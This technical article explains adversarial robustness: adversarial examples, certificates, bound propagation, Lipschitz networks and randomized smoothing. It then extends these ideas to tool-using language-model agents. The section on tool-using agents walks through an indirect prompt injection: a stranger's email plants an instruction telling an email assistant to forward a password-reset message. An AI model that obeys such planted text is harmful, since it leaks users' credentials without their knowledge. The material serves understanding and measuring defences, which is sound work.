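# Certified and empirical robustness of neural networks, and its extension to prompt injection in tool-using language model agents

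## What adversarial inputs, robustness claims and tool-using agents are

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning system keeps working correctly when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Much of what researchers know about it comes from image classifiers, for which they developed proofs that no small change to an image can alter the output, and measurements of how often a model withstands strong attacks. Robustness is now also a concern for language models that read email and web pages and act on what they read, because an attacker can write instructions into that material in the hope that the model follows them.

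### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes an image as a list of pixel values, returns a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes, so an attacker who wants to cause a mistake has to push the margin below zero. *SoK*, a survey of certified methods (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), treats robustness as the problem of finding the smallest margin over all the images the attacker may produce and checking whether it is still positive.

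For example, suppose a toy classifier takes images with only two pixels, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1. Its score for "cat" is 3*a* and its score for "dog" is 2*b* + 1. An image of a cat with *a* = 0.50 and *b* = 0.20 scores 1.5 for cat and 1.4 for dog, so the classifier correctly predicts cat by a margin of 0.1.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that very small changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. They treated the attack as an optimization problem, searching for the smallest change that would make the network assign a chosen wrong class while keeping every pixel in its legal range. A standard numerical optimizer solved this approximately, and for every network and every image they studied, it found a misclassified image that people could hardly tell from the original. The classifier AlexNet labeled every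 photograph in one altered set "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

Small crafted changes can cause more errors than much larger random noise. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, that the digits were hardly readable, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Crafted changes about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. The crafted images also caused errors in other networks, so an attacker may not need access to the target model. When the researchers somewhat enlarged a set of crafted changes and tested them on a network trained on entirely different images, its error rate was 43%, compared with under 3% for random noise of the same size.

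Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a classifier's score. In the toy classifier, lowering *a* by a small amount ε reduces the margin by 3ε, and raising *b* by ε reduces it by another 2ε. With *n* pixels and weights of average size *m*, the total shift is ε × *m* × *n*, which grows with the number of pixels even though no single pixel moves by more than ε. For a 784-pixel digit with weights averaging 1, a change of 0.01 per pixel can shift a score by 7.84. Random noise mostly fails to do this because the changes that raise the score cancel those that lower it.

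Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same effect to appear. They tested this with a single-step attack that uses the network's gradient (the rate at which the error changes with each pixel) to move every pixel by ε in the direction that should increase the error. In the best-known demonstration, reproduced in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), changing each pixel by 0.007 makes a network classify a panda as a "gibbon". With a much larger ε of 0.25, the attack produced error rates of 99.9% on a shallow digit classifier and 89.4% on a stronger network. Changes of that size are visible, but people can still read the digits easily. The success of such a crude attack is decent evidence for the linear account, but it hasn't settled the question. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small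 Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) cites several later attempts at an explanation.

### Measuring the size of a change

Proving anything about a "small change" requires defining it first. Most work on images uses one of two distances. The L-infinity distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

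Take the toy image again and lower *a* from 0.50 to 0.47 while raising *b* from 0.20 to 0.24. The changes are 0.03 and 0.04. The L-infinity distance is 0.04, and the L2 distance is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. (The new scores are 1.41 for cat and 1.48 for dog, so this is an adversarial example.)

With two pixels, the images within a given L-infinity distance of the original form a square around it, and those within a given L2 distance form a circle. For a distance of 0.04, the altered image is on the edge of the square but outside the circle. The two distances differ far more in realistic images. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.1 and an L2 distance of 2.8. A reported robustness of "up to 0.1" therefore means very little unless the paper specifies which distance it uses.

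### The three parts of a robustness claim

A robustness claim states that a given property of the output holds for every input in the attack set, which contains all the inputs an attacker is allowed to produce from a given clean input. In the notation of Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a claim consists of a condition on the input, a run of the network, and a condition on the output. For example, a claim might state that if every pixel of an image differs from the corresponding pixel in a given image of a digit by at most 0.1, running the network on either image produces the same predicted class. A single counterexample, meaning an input that meets the first condition but violates the last, refutes the claim.

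Claims of this form also cover properties other than image robustness. In one of the textbook's examples, a network steers an aircraft away from intruders by scoring each possible manoeuvre and choosing the one with the lowest score. The claim is that the score for doing nothing stays below 1,500 whenever the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and the speeds of the two aircraft are in a certain range.

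A reader can check the attack set, the property and the system in a robustness claim separately, and any of them can fall short of what the reader needs. A proof for changes of 0.1 per pixel does not cover a sticker that replaces fifty pixels. For text, a proof that covers swapping one word for a synonym does not cover swapping two.

The property usually requires only that the prediction stay the same. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) points out that a stable prediction need not be correct, since only the test image at the centre of each region has a human label. If the classifier gets that image wrong, a proof of stability shows that it gives the same wrong answer throughout the region.

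The system is the part of a robustness claim that is easiest to overlook. A proof covers one particular function. If engineers later replace the network with a smaller, faster one, the old proof doesn't carry over, and the claim that the two networks agree needs its own proof. The same goes for any software wrapped around the network.

Albarghouthi agrees with those in his field who think that writing down the right claim is harder than proving it. This is much more plausible for systems that take actions than for image classifiers, where an obvious choice is to claim that a small change to the image won't change its label.

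### Certificates and measured results

A certificate is a proof, or a statement with a known probability of error, that the property holds for every input in the attack set. For the toy classifier, a short calculation covers all of these infinitely many images without testing any of them. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the most an attacker can do is lower *a* and raise *b* by ε, which reduces the margin by 5ε. The margin starts at 0.1, so the prediction cannot change if ε is below 0.02.

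A measured result comes from running attacks, and it covers only the attacks that were tried. Suppose a tester allows changes of up to 0.04 per pixel and tries raising both pixels by 0.04. The scores become 1.62 and 1.48, so the prediction stays the same, with a bigger margin than before. This doesn't show that the classifier is robust at 0.04, because the adversarial example worked out earlier also stays within 0.04 per pixel but changes the pixels in a different direction.

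Failing to obtain a certificate is also inconclusive. A cruder method might round both weights up to 3 and calculate a possible loss of 6ε. At ε = 0.018 that is 0.108, which exceeds the margin, so the method issues no certificate, even though the true worst-case loss is 0.09 and the image is safe. Li and colleagues note that when a real method returns "not verified", either the input is vulnerable or the method is too loose. Such methods are sound, meaning that whatever they prove is true, but incomplete, meaning that they cannot prove every true claim. Complete methods exist, but the problem they solve is NP-complete, and in the worst case their running time can grow extremely fast with the size of the network. Some certificates are also probabilistic, with a small error rate fixed in advance, such as 0.1%.

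Over a whole test set, these ideas turn into percentages. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a method issues a certificate at a given attack size. Robust accuracy is the share that the model still classifies correctly after a specified attack. The true worst-case figure, which is usually unknown, lies between them:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust share ≤ robust accuracy under attack

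Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, give an example in which the gap is easy to see. For one network trained on MNIST, an expensive certification method used alone certified 22% of inputs. Running a cheap method first, and the expensive one only on what was left, certified 36%. The network was the same in both cases. All that improved was the ability to prove things about it, partly because the expensive method failed to finish its calculation on some inputs that the cheap one could handle. The upper bound was 48%. So somewhere between 36% and 48% of the inputs were truly robust, and for the remaining 12% nobody knew. (Terminology in the field is loose: Maleki and colleagues call the certified share "empirical robust accuracy", a phrase most readers would take to mean the result of an attack.)

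Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. It can differ from 100% minus robust accuracy. If a model classifies 90 of 100 clean images correctly and 60 after the attack, its robust accuracy is 60%. A tester who attacks only the 90 correctly classified images will report an ASR of 33% (30 of 90) rather than 40%.

### Language models that use tools

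A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again. The context window is the maximum sequence length the model can process. The sequence must contain all the text the model uses in a given step, including the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, any documents, and what the model has written so far.

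An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools. For example, an email assistant might have one tool that opens the inbox and another that sends mail, and a user might ask it to summarize the inbox.

1. The software places the developer's instructions, a description of the two tools and the user's request in the context window.
2. The model writes a tool call, a structured request to open the inbox.
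3. The software carries out the call and appends the text of the messages to the context.
4. The model runs again on the longer sequence, and either writes another tool call or writes the summary, which ends the loop.

Now suppose that one of the messages comes from a stranger, who asks a harmless question about an invoice and then writes that any assistant processing this mailbox must first forward the latest password-reset message to a certain address. The model may summarize that line along with the rest of the message, or it may treat it as an instruction. If it treats it as an instruction, step 4 produces a correctly formed call to send mail, which is within the assistant's permissions, and the software executes it. The user still gets a good summary and has no reason to suspect anything.

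This is an indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in material that an agent reads. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. It compares this with SQL injection, an old flaw in which a database executes text typed into a web form as part of a command.

A robustness claim about the assistant has the same three parts. The attack set might be every message a stranger could send. The property might be that the assistant sends no mail the user didn't ask for. The system might be the model alone, or the model together with the software that executes its calls, and whether the claim holds may depend on which is chosen. If the software asks the user to approve every outgoing message, the property can hold for the assistant even when the planted line causes the model to try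 to send one.

Measurement carries over more directly. If a tester plants such a message in 100 inboxes and the assistant forwards the reset message in 5, the attack success rate (ASR) is 5%. Because a stranger can send ten emails about as easily as one, ASR@k counts an attack as successful if any of *k* attempts succeeds. At 5% per attempt, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once in about 40% of cases, though this is only a rough guide because real attempts on the same inbox are unlikely to be independent. Testers also need to report utility, the share of the user's tasks that the assistant completes, because an assistant that refuses to open any mail has an ASR of zero.

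### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though people often confuse the two. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) describes a user who designs prompts to make a model produce objectionable content that its developer meant it to refuse. In the email example, the user is the victim, and the text need not contain anything objectionable. Forwarding a message is normal for an email assistant, but here the instruction to do so came from the attacker rather than the user.

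Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, has insisted that it is different from jailbreaking. By his definitions, reproduced in the maxime.sh blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection requires an application that joins trusted and untrusted text, while jailbreaking is an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into the model. An earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy listed jailbreaking under prompt injection, which Willison called a misclassification in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a note on that edition. The 2025 edition uses "direct prompting attack" when the attacker is the system's primary user, and treats jailbreaking as one kind of direct prompting attack. A single attack can still involve both prompt injection and jailbreaking, since a planted message may contain a jailbreak.

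The meaning of "prompt injection" determines what a claimed guarantee covers. The tutorial slides *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* (Delattre and Cao, 2025) use the term as a heading for strings that users append to harmful requests to get past a chatbot's refusals. The certified defence they present under the same name is a filter that detects harmful requests. A certificate for that filter would not protect against the stranger's email, which asks only for a message to be forwarded.

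## Proving a bound by calculation through the network

A short calculation could certify the two-pixel classifier because its scores were linear in the pixels. Real networks have nonlinear hidden units (intermediate numbers the network computes) between the pixels and the scores, so nobody can find the most harmful change just by looking at the weights. Bound propagation instead calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain every value an attacker could produce. The last range gives a lower bound on the margin, which is a certificate if it is positive.

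A small network is enough to compare the main methods. It has two inputs, *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0.5, and two hidden units. Each unit applies the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)
*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

The margin is *h*₂ − *h*₁, which is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 on the clean input. The attacker may change each input by up to *r*, the L-infinity radius.

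### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) tracks the lowest and highest possible value of every unit. At a radius of 0.1 it goes as follows.

1. *x*₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and *x*₂ between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7, and *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 1.3 and 1.7.
3. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged.
4. The margin is at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6.

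This is a valid certificate, but the true minimum is 0.8. When both units are positive, the margin simplifies to 2*x*₂, and *x*₂ is at least 0.4. Step 4 gives a lower number because it combines the smallest *h*₂, which requires *x*₁ = 0.9, with the largest *h*₁, which requires *x*₁ = 1.1, although no single input has both values of *x*₁.

At a radius of 0.3, the same steps put *h*₁ between 0 and 1.1 and *h*₂ between 0.9 and 2.1, so the lower bound is −0.2. The true minimum is 0.4, so the input is robust, but IBP fails to certify it. IBP's advantage is that it takes only about as much computation as running the network twice.

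### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps a formula in the original inputs for each unit, where IBP keeps only two numbers. In CROWN, a widely used version, each unit gets one straight line that lies above its true value and one that lies below. If the range of a ReLU's input *z* doesn't cross zero, the ReLU is already a straight line there and nothing is lost. If the range runs from a negative number *l* to a positive number *u*, the upper line joins the two ends of the curve:

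ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*) / (*u* − *l*)

The lower line is α*z*, for any α between 0 and 1.

At a radius of 0.1 neither unit crosses zero, so CROWN obtains 2*x*₂ and the exact answer of 0.8. At 0.3, *x*₁ − *x*₂ runs from −0.1 to 1.1, and the upper line for *h*₁ is 0.917(*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0.1). Subtracting this from *x*₁ + *x*₂ gives

margin ≥ 0.083*x*₁ + 1.917*x*₂ − 0.092

which is smallest at *x*₁ = 0.7 and *x*₂ = 0.2, where it equals 0.35. That is slightly below the true 0.4 but comfortably positive, so the input now has its certificate. The improvement comes from using the same *x*₁ throughout.

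CROWN takes more computation than IBP because it traces each layer's formulas back through all the earlier layers. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes α, repeating the calculation many times to raise the final bound.

### Branch and bound

At a radius of 0.45 the linear bound is −0.1, although the true minimum is 0.1. Branch and bound tightens the bound by splitting the problem at a unit whose sign is uncertain, here *h*₁.

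- If *x*₁ − *x*₂ ≥ 0, then *h*₁ = *x*₁ − *x*₂ and the margin is 2*x*₂, which is at least 0.1.
- If *x*₁ − *x*₂ ≤ 0, then *h*₁ = 0 and the margin is *x*₁ + *x*₂, which is at least 0.55 + 0.05 = 0.6.

Both cases are positive, so the input is robust, and the smaller bound is exact.

The bound of 0.6 is lower than necessary because it is reached at *x*₁ = 0.55 and *x*₂ = 0.05, which violate the condition that defines the second case. β-CROWN includes this condition by adding β(*x*₁ − *x*₂) to the margin, for some β ≥ 0. In the second case this term is never positive, so a lower bound on the sum is also a lower bound on the margin. With β = 1 the sum is 2*x*₁, and the bound rises to 1.1. The verdict here does not change, but in a large network tighter bounds on each case mean fewer further splits.

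| Radius | Intervals | Linear relaxation | Branch and bound | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.45 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Branch and bound is a complete method for ReLU networks, but *k* uncertain units can produce 2^*k* cases, which is over a billion for 30 units. In practice, a verifier drops each case as soon as its bound turns positive and stops at a time limit, which still leaves a usable bound. Wang et al., in *Beta-CROWN*, stopped early and certified more inputs than semidefinite programming, usually the tightest incomplete method, in about a thousandth of the time.

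### What current verifiers can handle

The best public evidence on size comes from an annual competition in which verification tools attempt the same problems on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked α,β-CROWN, which combines the techniques above, first of seven tools. The same family of methods performed best again the following year, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

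The largest network in the 2025 competition was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 questions about it, with 17 proofs and one counterexample. Some of these proofs were easier than the network's size suggests, because the permitted changes ranged from a single pixel to the whole image, and changing one pixel leaves very little to bound.

Much smaller networks can be harder to verify, so parameter count alone is a poor predictor of what a verifier can do. On two CIFAR-100 classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters (CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 classes), the tool proved 100 of 200 properties, refuted 29, and left 71 undecided after 100 seconds each. The proposers of the benchmark had already removed the images that plain CROWN could verify, so these figures aren't certified accuracies. By contrast, α,β-CROWN settled all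 21 properties for a group of image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters, in which only five input numbers vary.

The verifier can also be wrong. One benchmark in the 2025 competition consists of 50 properties that are all false, with counterexamples hidden where ordinary attacks are unlikely to find them. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 50, but two other tools reported 12 and 18 of the false properties as proved. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, because of rounding. In the long term, the organizers aim to require each tool to produce a proof that can be checked separately, which would be an improvement on trusting a large and complicated program.

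### Why the bounds loosen with depth

Dividing the first layer of the example by √2 makes it a rotation by 45 degrees, which changes no distances. Eight of these rotations in a row, with no attack or nonlinearity, bring every point back to where it started. But the interval calculation makes the intervals √2 times wider at each rotation, so after eight layers they are 16 times too wide.

Linear relaxation introduces no error at the rotations. Its errors come from ReLUs whose input range crosses zero. These errors compound because a loose range in an early layer makes more of the ranges in later layers cross zero, which loosens the ranges after them. Branch and bound can correct this, but it then has more units to split.

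### Certified training

Certified training is meant to produce networks that are both robust and easy to verify. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) treats these two properties as logically independent. For each training image, the software calculates the worst scores the bounds allow (the lowest for the correct class and the highest for the others) and adjusts the weights to reduce the error on those scores.

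Wong and Kolter did this in 2018 with a linear relaxation. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues used plain intervals, a cruder bound, and surprisingly got better certified results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a set of house numbers. Their explanation is that interval bounds are weak for ordinary networks, but a network trained against them adapts until they become tight, while more sophisticated bounds tend to be hard to optimize and scale. In *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019), Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues added a penalty for wide intervals in the hidden layers and got comparable results with fewer training steps.

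Adapting to the bounds uses up some of the network's flexibility and usually lowers its clean accuracy. Two recent papers use distillation to try to recover some of that accuracy: a network being trained for certification also learns from a "teacher" that was trained to withstand attacks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports improvements about as large as those of the best earlier methods, but with noticeably more computation. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses a seven-layer network for both teacher and student to match the recent literature, so certified training of this kind is evidently still done on small networks. It tests L-infinity radii of 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

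### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

A different approach is to design the network so that no bound has to be propagated afterwards. A function has Lipschitz constant *L* if moving the input by a distance *d* never moves the output by more than *L* × *d*. If *L* is known for the vector of class scores, the margin converts directly into a certified L2 radius:

radius = margin / (√2 × *L*)

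The factor of √2 appears because the margin is the difference between two scores, and that difference can change by up to √2 times the distance the score vector moves. Computing the certificate takes one ordinary run of the network.

In the running example, the first layer multiplies every L2 distance by exactly √2, and ReLU never increases distances, so *L* is at most √2. The margin of 1.0 gives a radius of 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5. In this case the radius is exact, because the nearest input with a margin of zero is (1, 0), at a distance of 0.5.

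Ordinary networks do far worse because the usual estimate of *L* multiplies the constants of the individual layers, which assumes that every layer stretches the same direction as much as it can. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse. Together they change nothing, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 4. With ten such pairs, the product is about a million, so the certified radius is about a million times too small.

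Designers therefore restrict each layer to a constant of 1, preferably with weight matrices that act as rotations or reflections. These matrices preserve L2 distances, so multiplying the constants loses nothing. Rotations are therefore ideal here, although they work badly with intervals. The strongest reported results are in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). Its networks keep the weight matrices orthogonal throughout training and mix information across the image by shifting parts of it by one position, which also preserves distances.

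| Dataset | L2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 512 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | 512 million |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 2 billion |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 2 billion |

The CIFAR-10 results depend on extra training images made by a generative model. Without them, the best result at 36/255 was 73.2%. On ImageNet, the gain from size depends on the radius. At radius 1 the improvement is large, since the previous best Lipschitz network certified 14.2%. At 36/255, the two-billion-parameter network did only half a percentage point better than an earlier network with 86 million parameters, which reached 40.7%, though the earlier network used extra images and the larger one did not. Clean accuracy is also much lower, at 41% to 57%, than the well over 80% that ordinary ImageNet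 classifiers reach.

The radii are small. An L2 change of 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by about two thirds of one step on the usual 0–255 scale. Changing every value by a full step gives an L2 distance of 55/255, which is outside that radius. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* nonetheless treats Lipschitz-based methods as the clear leaders for L-infinity claims on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

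### Attention and transformers

Language models are transformers, and their central component, attention, is hard for all of these methods. For each token, an attention layer calculates a score against every other token, converts the scores into weights that sum to 1 (softmax), and outputs the weighted average of one value from each token.

The scores are products of two quantities that both depend on the input, and interval arithmetic gives loose bounds because it ignores this shared dependence. If *x* lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts *x* × *x* between −1 and 1 as well, although a square is never negative. Softmax loosens the bounds further. If two tokens have scores between −1 and 1, each weight can be anything from 0.12 to 0.88. If both tokens carry the value 1, the output must be exactly 1, because the weights sum to 1, but interval arithmetic puts it between 0.24 and 1.76.

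*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) carries linear bounds through attention, which preserves some of these connections, and *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) tightens the softmax bounds. Lipschitz methods work no better. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant because its scores grow with the square of the input. Delattre and Cao describe modified versions that have one, but the bounds grow with the length of the text and are too loose to be useful at thousands of tokens. LipNeXt scales to two billion parameters partly by omitting attention. Randomized smoothing avoids these size limits because it only requires running the model.

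The transformers that verifiers have handled on ordinary image inputs are tiny. The 2025 competition included two transformer image classifiers, with two and three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, that the proposers had deliberately kept shallow and narrow. The property to verify was that a CIFAR-10 image keeps its label when every pixel value changes by at most 1/255. α,β-CROWN proved this for 125 of 200 images and left the other 75 undecided. The proposers had excluded images that were easy to attack or easy to verify, so the 62.5% success rate applies to hard cases. A language model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is about 90,000 times the size of the larger classifier.

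Like earlier work on text, *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) considers only encoders, the kind of transformer that classifies a sentence, for example by sentiment. It aims to prove that the label stays the same when the numbers representing the words change by at most ε. If a synonym's numbers fall within that range, the proof also covers replacing the original word with that synonym.

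In another benchmark from the 2025 competition, a language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The verifier examines only the classifier that takes those numbers as input, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the transformer that produces them. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 questions, with 433 proofs and 647 counterexamples. Each proof covers a box around a sample of rewordings of one sentence. Other rewordings may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

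## Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing certifies a classifier by running it on many randomly altered copies of an input and counting its predictions. It doesn't compute bounds layer by layer, so it works on networks far too large for bound propagation. However, the certificate applies to a new classifier built from the original and has a small probability of being wrong.

### The certified radius

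The method can start from any classifier, called the base classifier. It adds independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to each pixel value of the image. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier is most likely to return for the noisy image.

Call the probability of that class *p*A and the probability of the runner-up *p*B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image within an L2 distance of

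*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.999) is 3.09.

For example, if σ is 0.5 and the base classifier labels 90% of noisy copies "cat" and 5% "dog", the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.64) = 0.73. If the runner-up's share is unknown, it is still at most 10%, and the formula simplifies to σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*A), which gives 0.64. The theorem holds for any base classifier.

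### The worst-case classifier

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. Suppose an attacker shifts the image by some amount. The noisy copies of the original image form a cloud around it, and the noisy copies of the attacked image form a second cloud of the same width that overlaps the first. The proof's only assumption about the base classifier is that it answers "cat" on 90% of the first cloud. The worst case is then the classifier that satisfies this assumption but answers "cat" on as little of the second cloud as possible.

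Such a classifier has to answer "cat" on 90% of the first cloud, so it should give that answer on images that are common in the first cloud and rare in the second. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result from 1933, shows that the optimal method is to rank all images by their probability in the first cloud divided by their probability in the second, and to answer "cat" from the top of the ranking down until those images make up 90% of the first cloud. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, this ratio depends only on how far an image lies in the direction of the attack, so the worst classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to that direction.

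In the example, the boundary lies 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64 from the original image. After a shift of length *s* towards it, the probability of "cat" is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − *s*/σ)

where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. A shift of 0.3 leaves "cat" with 75%. A shift of 0.64 leaves it with exactly 50%, and beyond that "dog" can win.

Since this worst-case classifier could exist, no proof that relies only on *p*A can certify a larger radius, though a real network may well be robust further out. For the two-pixel classifier from the first section, the certified radius is exact because the boundary is flat. Its nearest adversarial example is at an L2 distance of 0.028. With σ = 0.1, it classifies 60.9% of noisy copies as "cat", so the certified radius is 0.1 × Φ⁻¹(0.609), which is also 0.028.

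*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a second proof, which connects smoothing to Lipschitz networks. For each class, Φ⁻¹(*p*) changes by at most *s*/σ when the image moves by *s*. The leading class's value can fall at that rate while the runner-up's rises equally fast, so the two can meet once each has moved half the gap, which explains the factor of ½ in the theorem. Smoothing thus provides a known Lipschitz constant without restricting the layers.

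*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) introduced smoothing with a looser argument. It used differential privacy, which adds noise to computations on a database so that changing one record hardly affects the probability of any result. Here the image is the database and its pixels are the records. Suppose the noise guarantees that a small change to the image can raise or lower each class's average score by at most a factor of *e*^ε plus a constant δ. Such a change cannot alter the prediction if the top score exceeds *e*^(2ε) times the runner-up's score plus (1 + *e*^ε)δ. The factor *e*^ε is squared because the attack can lower the top score while raising the runner-up's.

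This was the first certified defence to work on ImageNet, but it certified only small radii. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) lists its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 as 16%, against 49% for Cohen and colleagues, although the two results used different networks as well as different proofs. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, also rates the worst-case argument as the best-performing way to obtain a smoothing certificate.

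### Certify or abstain

Nobody can compute *p*A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling.

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common class as a guess.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get the guessed class.
3. Use the count to calculate a lower bound on *p*A that is correct with a probability of at least 99.9%.
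4. If the bound is above 0.5, return the class and the radius σ × Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 needs fresh copies because the class that won in step 1 may have won by chance, and counting the same copies again would inflate the estimate. If step 1 picks the wrong class, that class normally fails to get a clear majority in step 2, and the procedure abstains.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and 90,000 of the 100,000 copies come out as "cat". The lower bound is 0.897 and the radius is 0.63, nearly the same as the 0.64 from the exact probability. Sampling costs much more when the classifier is almost always right, because Φ⁻¹ rises steeply near 1. If all *n* samples agree, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/*n*), since a class with any lower probability would win all *n* draws less than 0.1% of the time. With σ = 0.5 this gives:

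| Samples, all agreeing | Lower bound on *p*A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

A classifier that labels every input "cat" is robust at any distance, but randomized smoothing with 100,000 samples certifies it only up to a radius of 1.91. Extra samples soon increase the certified radius very little, so certifying larger radii requires more noise.

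### What the confidence level covers

The 0.1% is the probability that an unlucky draw of noise produces a false certificate, not a probability over attacks. If the estimate of *p*A is sound, the guarantee covers every image an attacker could choose within the radius.

The error probability applies to each image separately, so over 10,000 test images the procedure could issue up to ten false certificates on average. Cohen and colleagues therefore call their figures "approximate" certified accuracy, though they found that correcting for this makes a negligible difference.

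Hu and colleagues, whose LipNeXt networks provide deterministic certificates, argue that even a 0.1% chance of error is too high for security-critical uses, and that reducing it requires many more samples. But when all samples agree, reducing the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million takes only twice as many samples for the same radius. Deterministic certificates can also be wrong because of software errors, as the false proofs in the 2025 verification competition showed.

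The certificate applies to an ideal smoothed classifier with exact probabilities, but a deployed system can only approximate it by taking a vote among a limited number of noisy copies of the input. The system abstains if the vote is too close. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

Even within the certified radius, an attacker may be able to change the image so that the probability of "cat" falls to just over one half, which makes the deployed system abstain most of the time. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the leading class keeps a clear lead. The abstentions matter less if the system can safely hand an unclear image to a person than if it has to act at once.

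### Getting the base model to tolerate noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but it's only useful if the classifier still recognizes noisy images. The noise is very large compared with the attacks it protects against. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has an L2 length of about 194, roughly a hundred times the radius of 1.91 in the table above. Smoothing is possible because random noise does far less damage than a crafted change of the same length, as Szegedy and colleagues found with handwritten digits.

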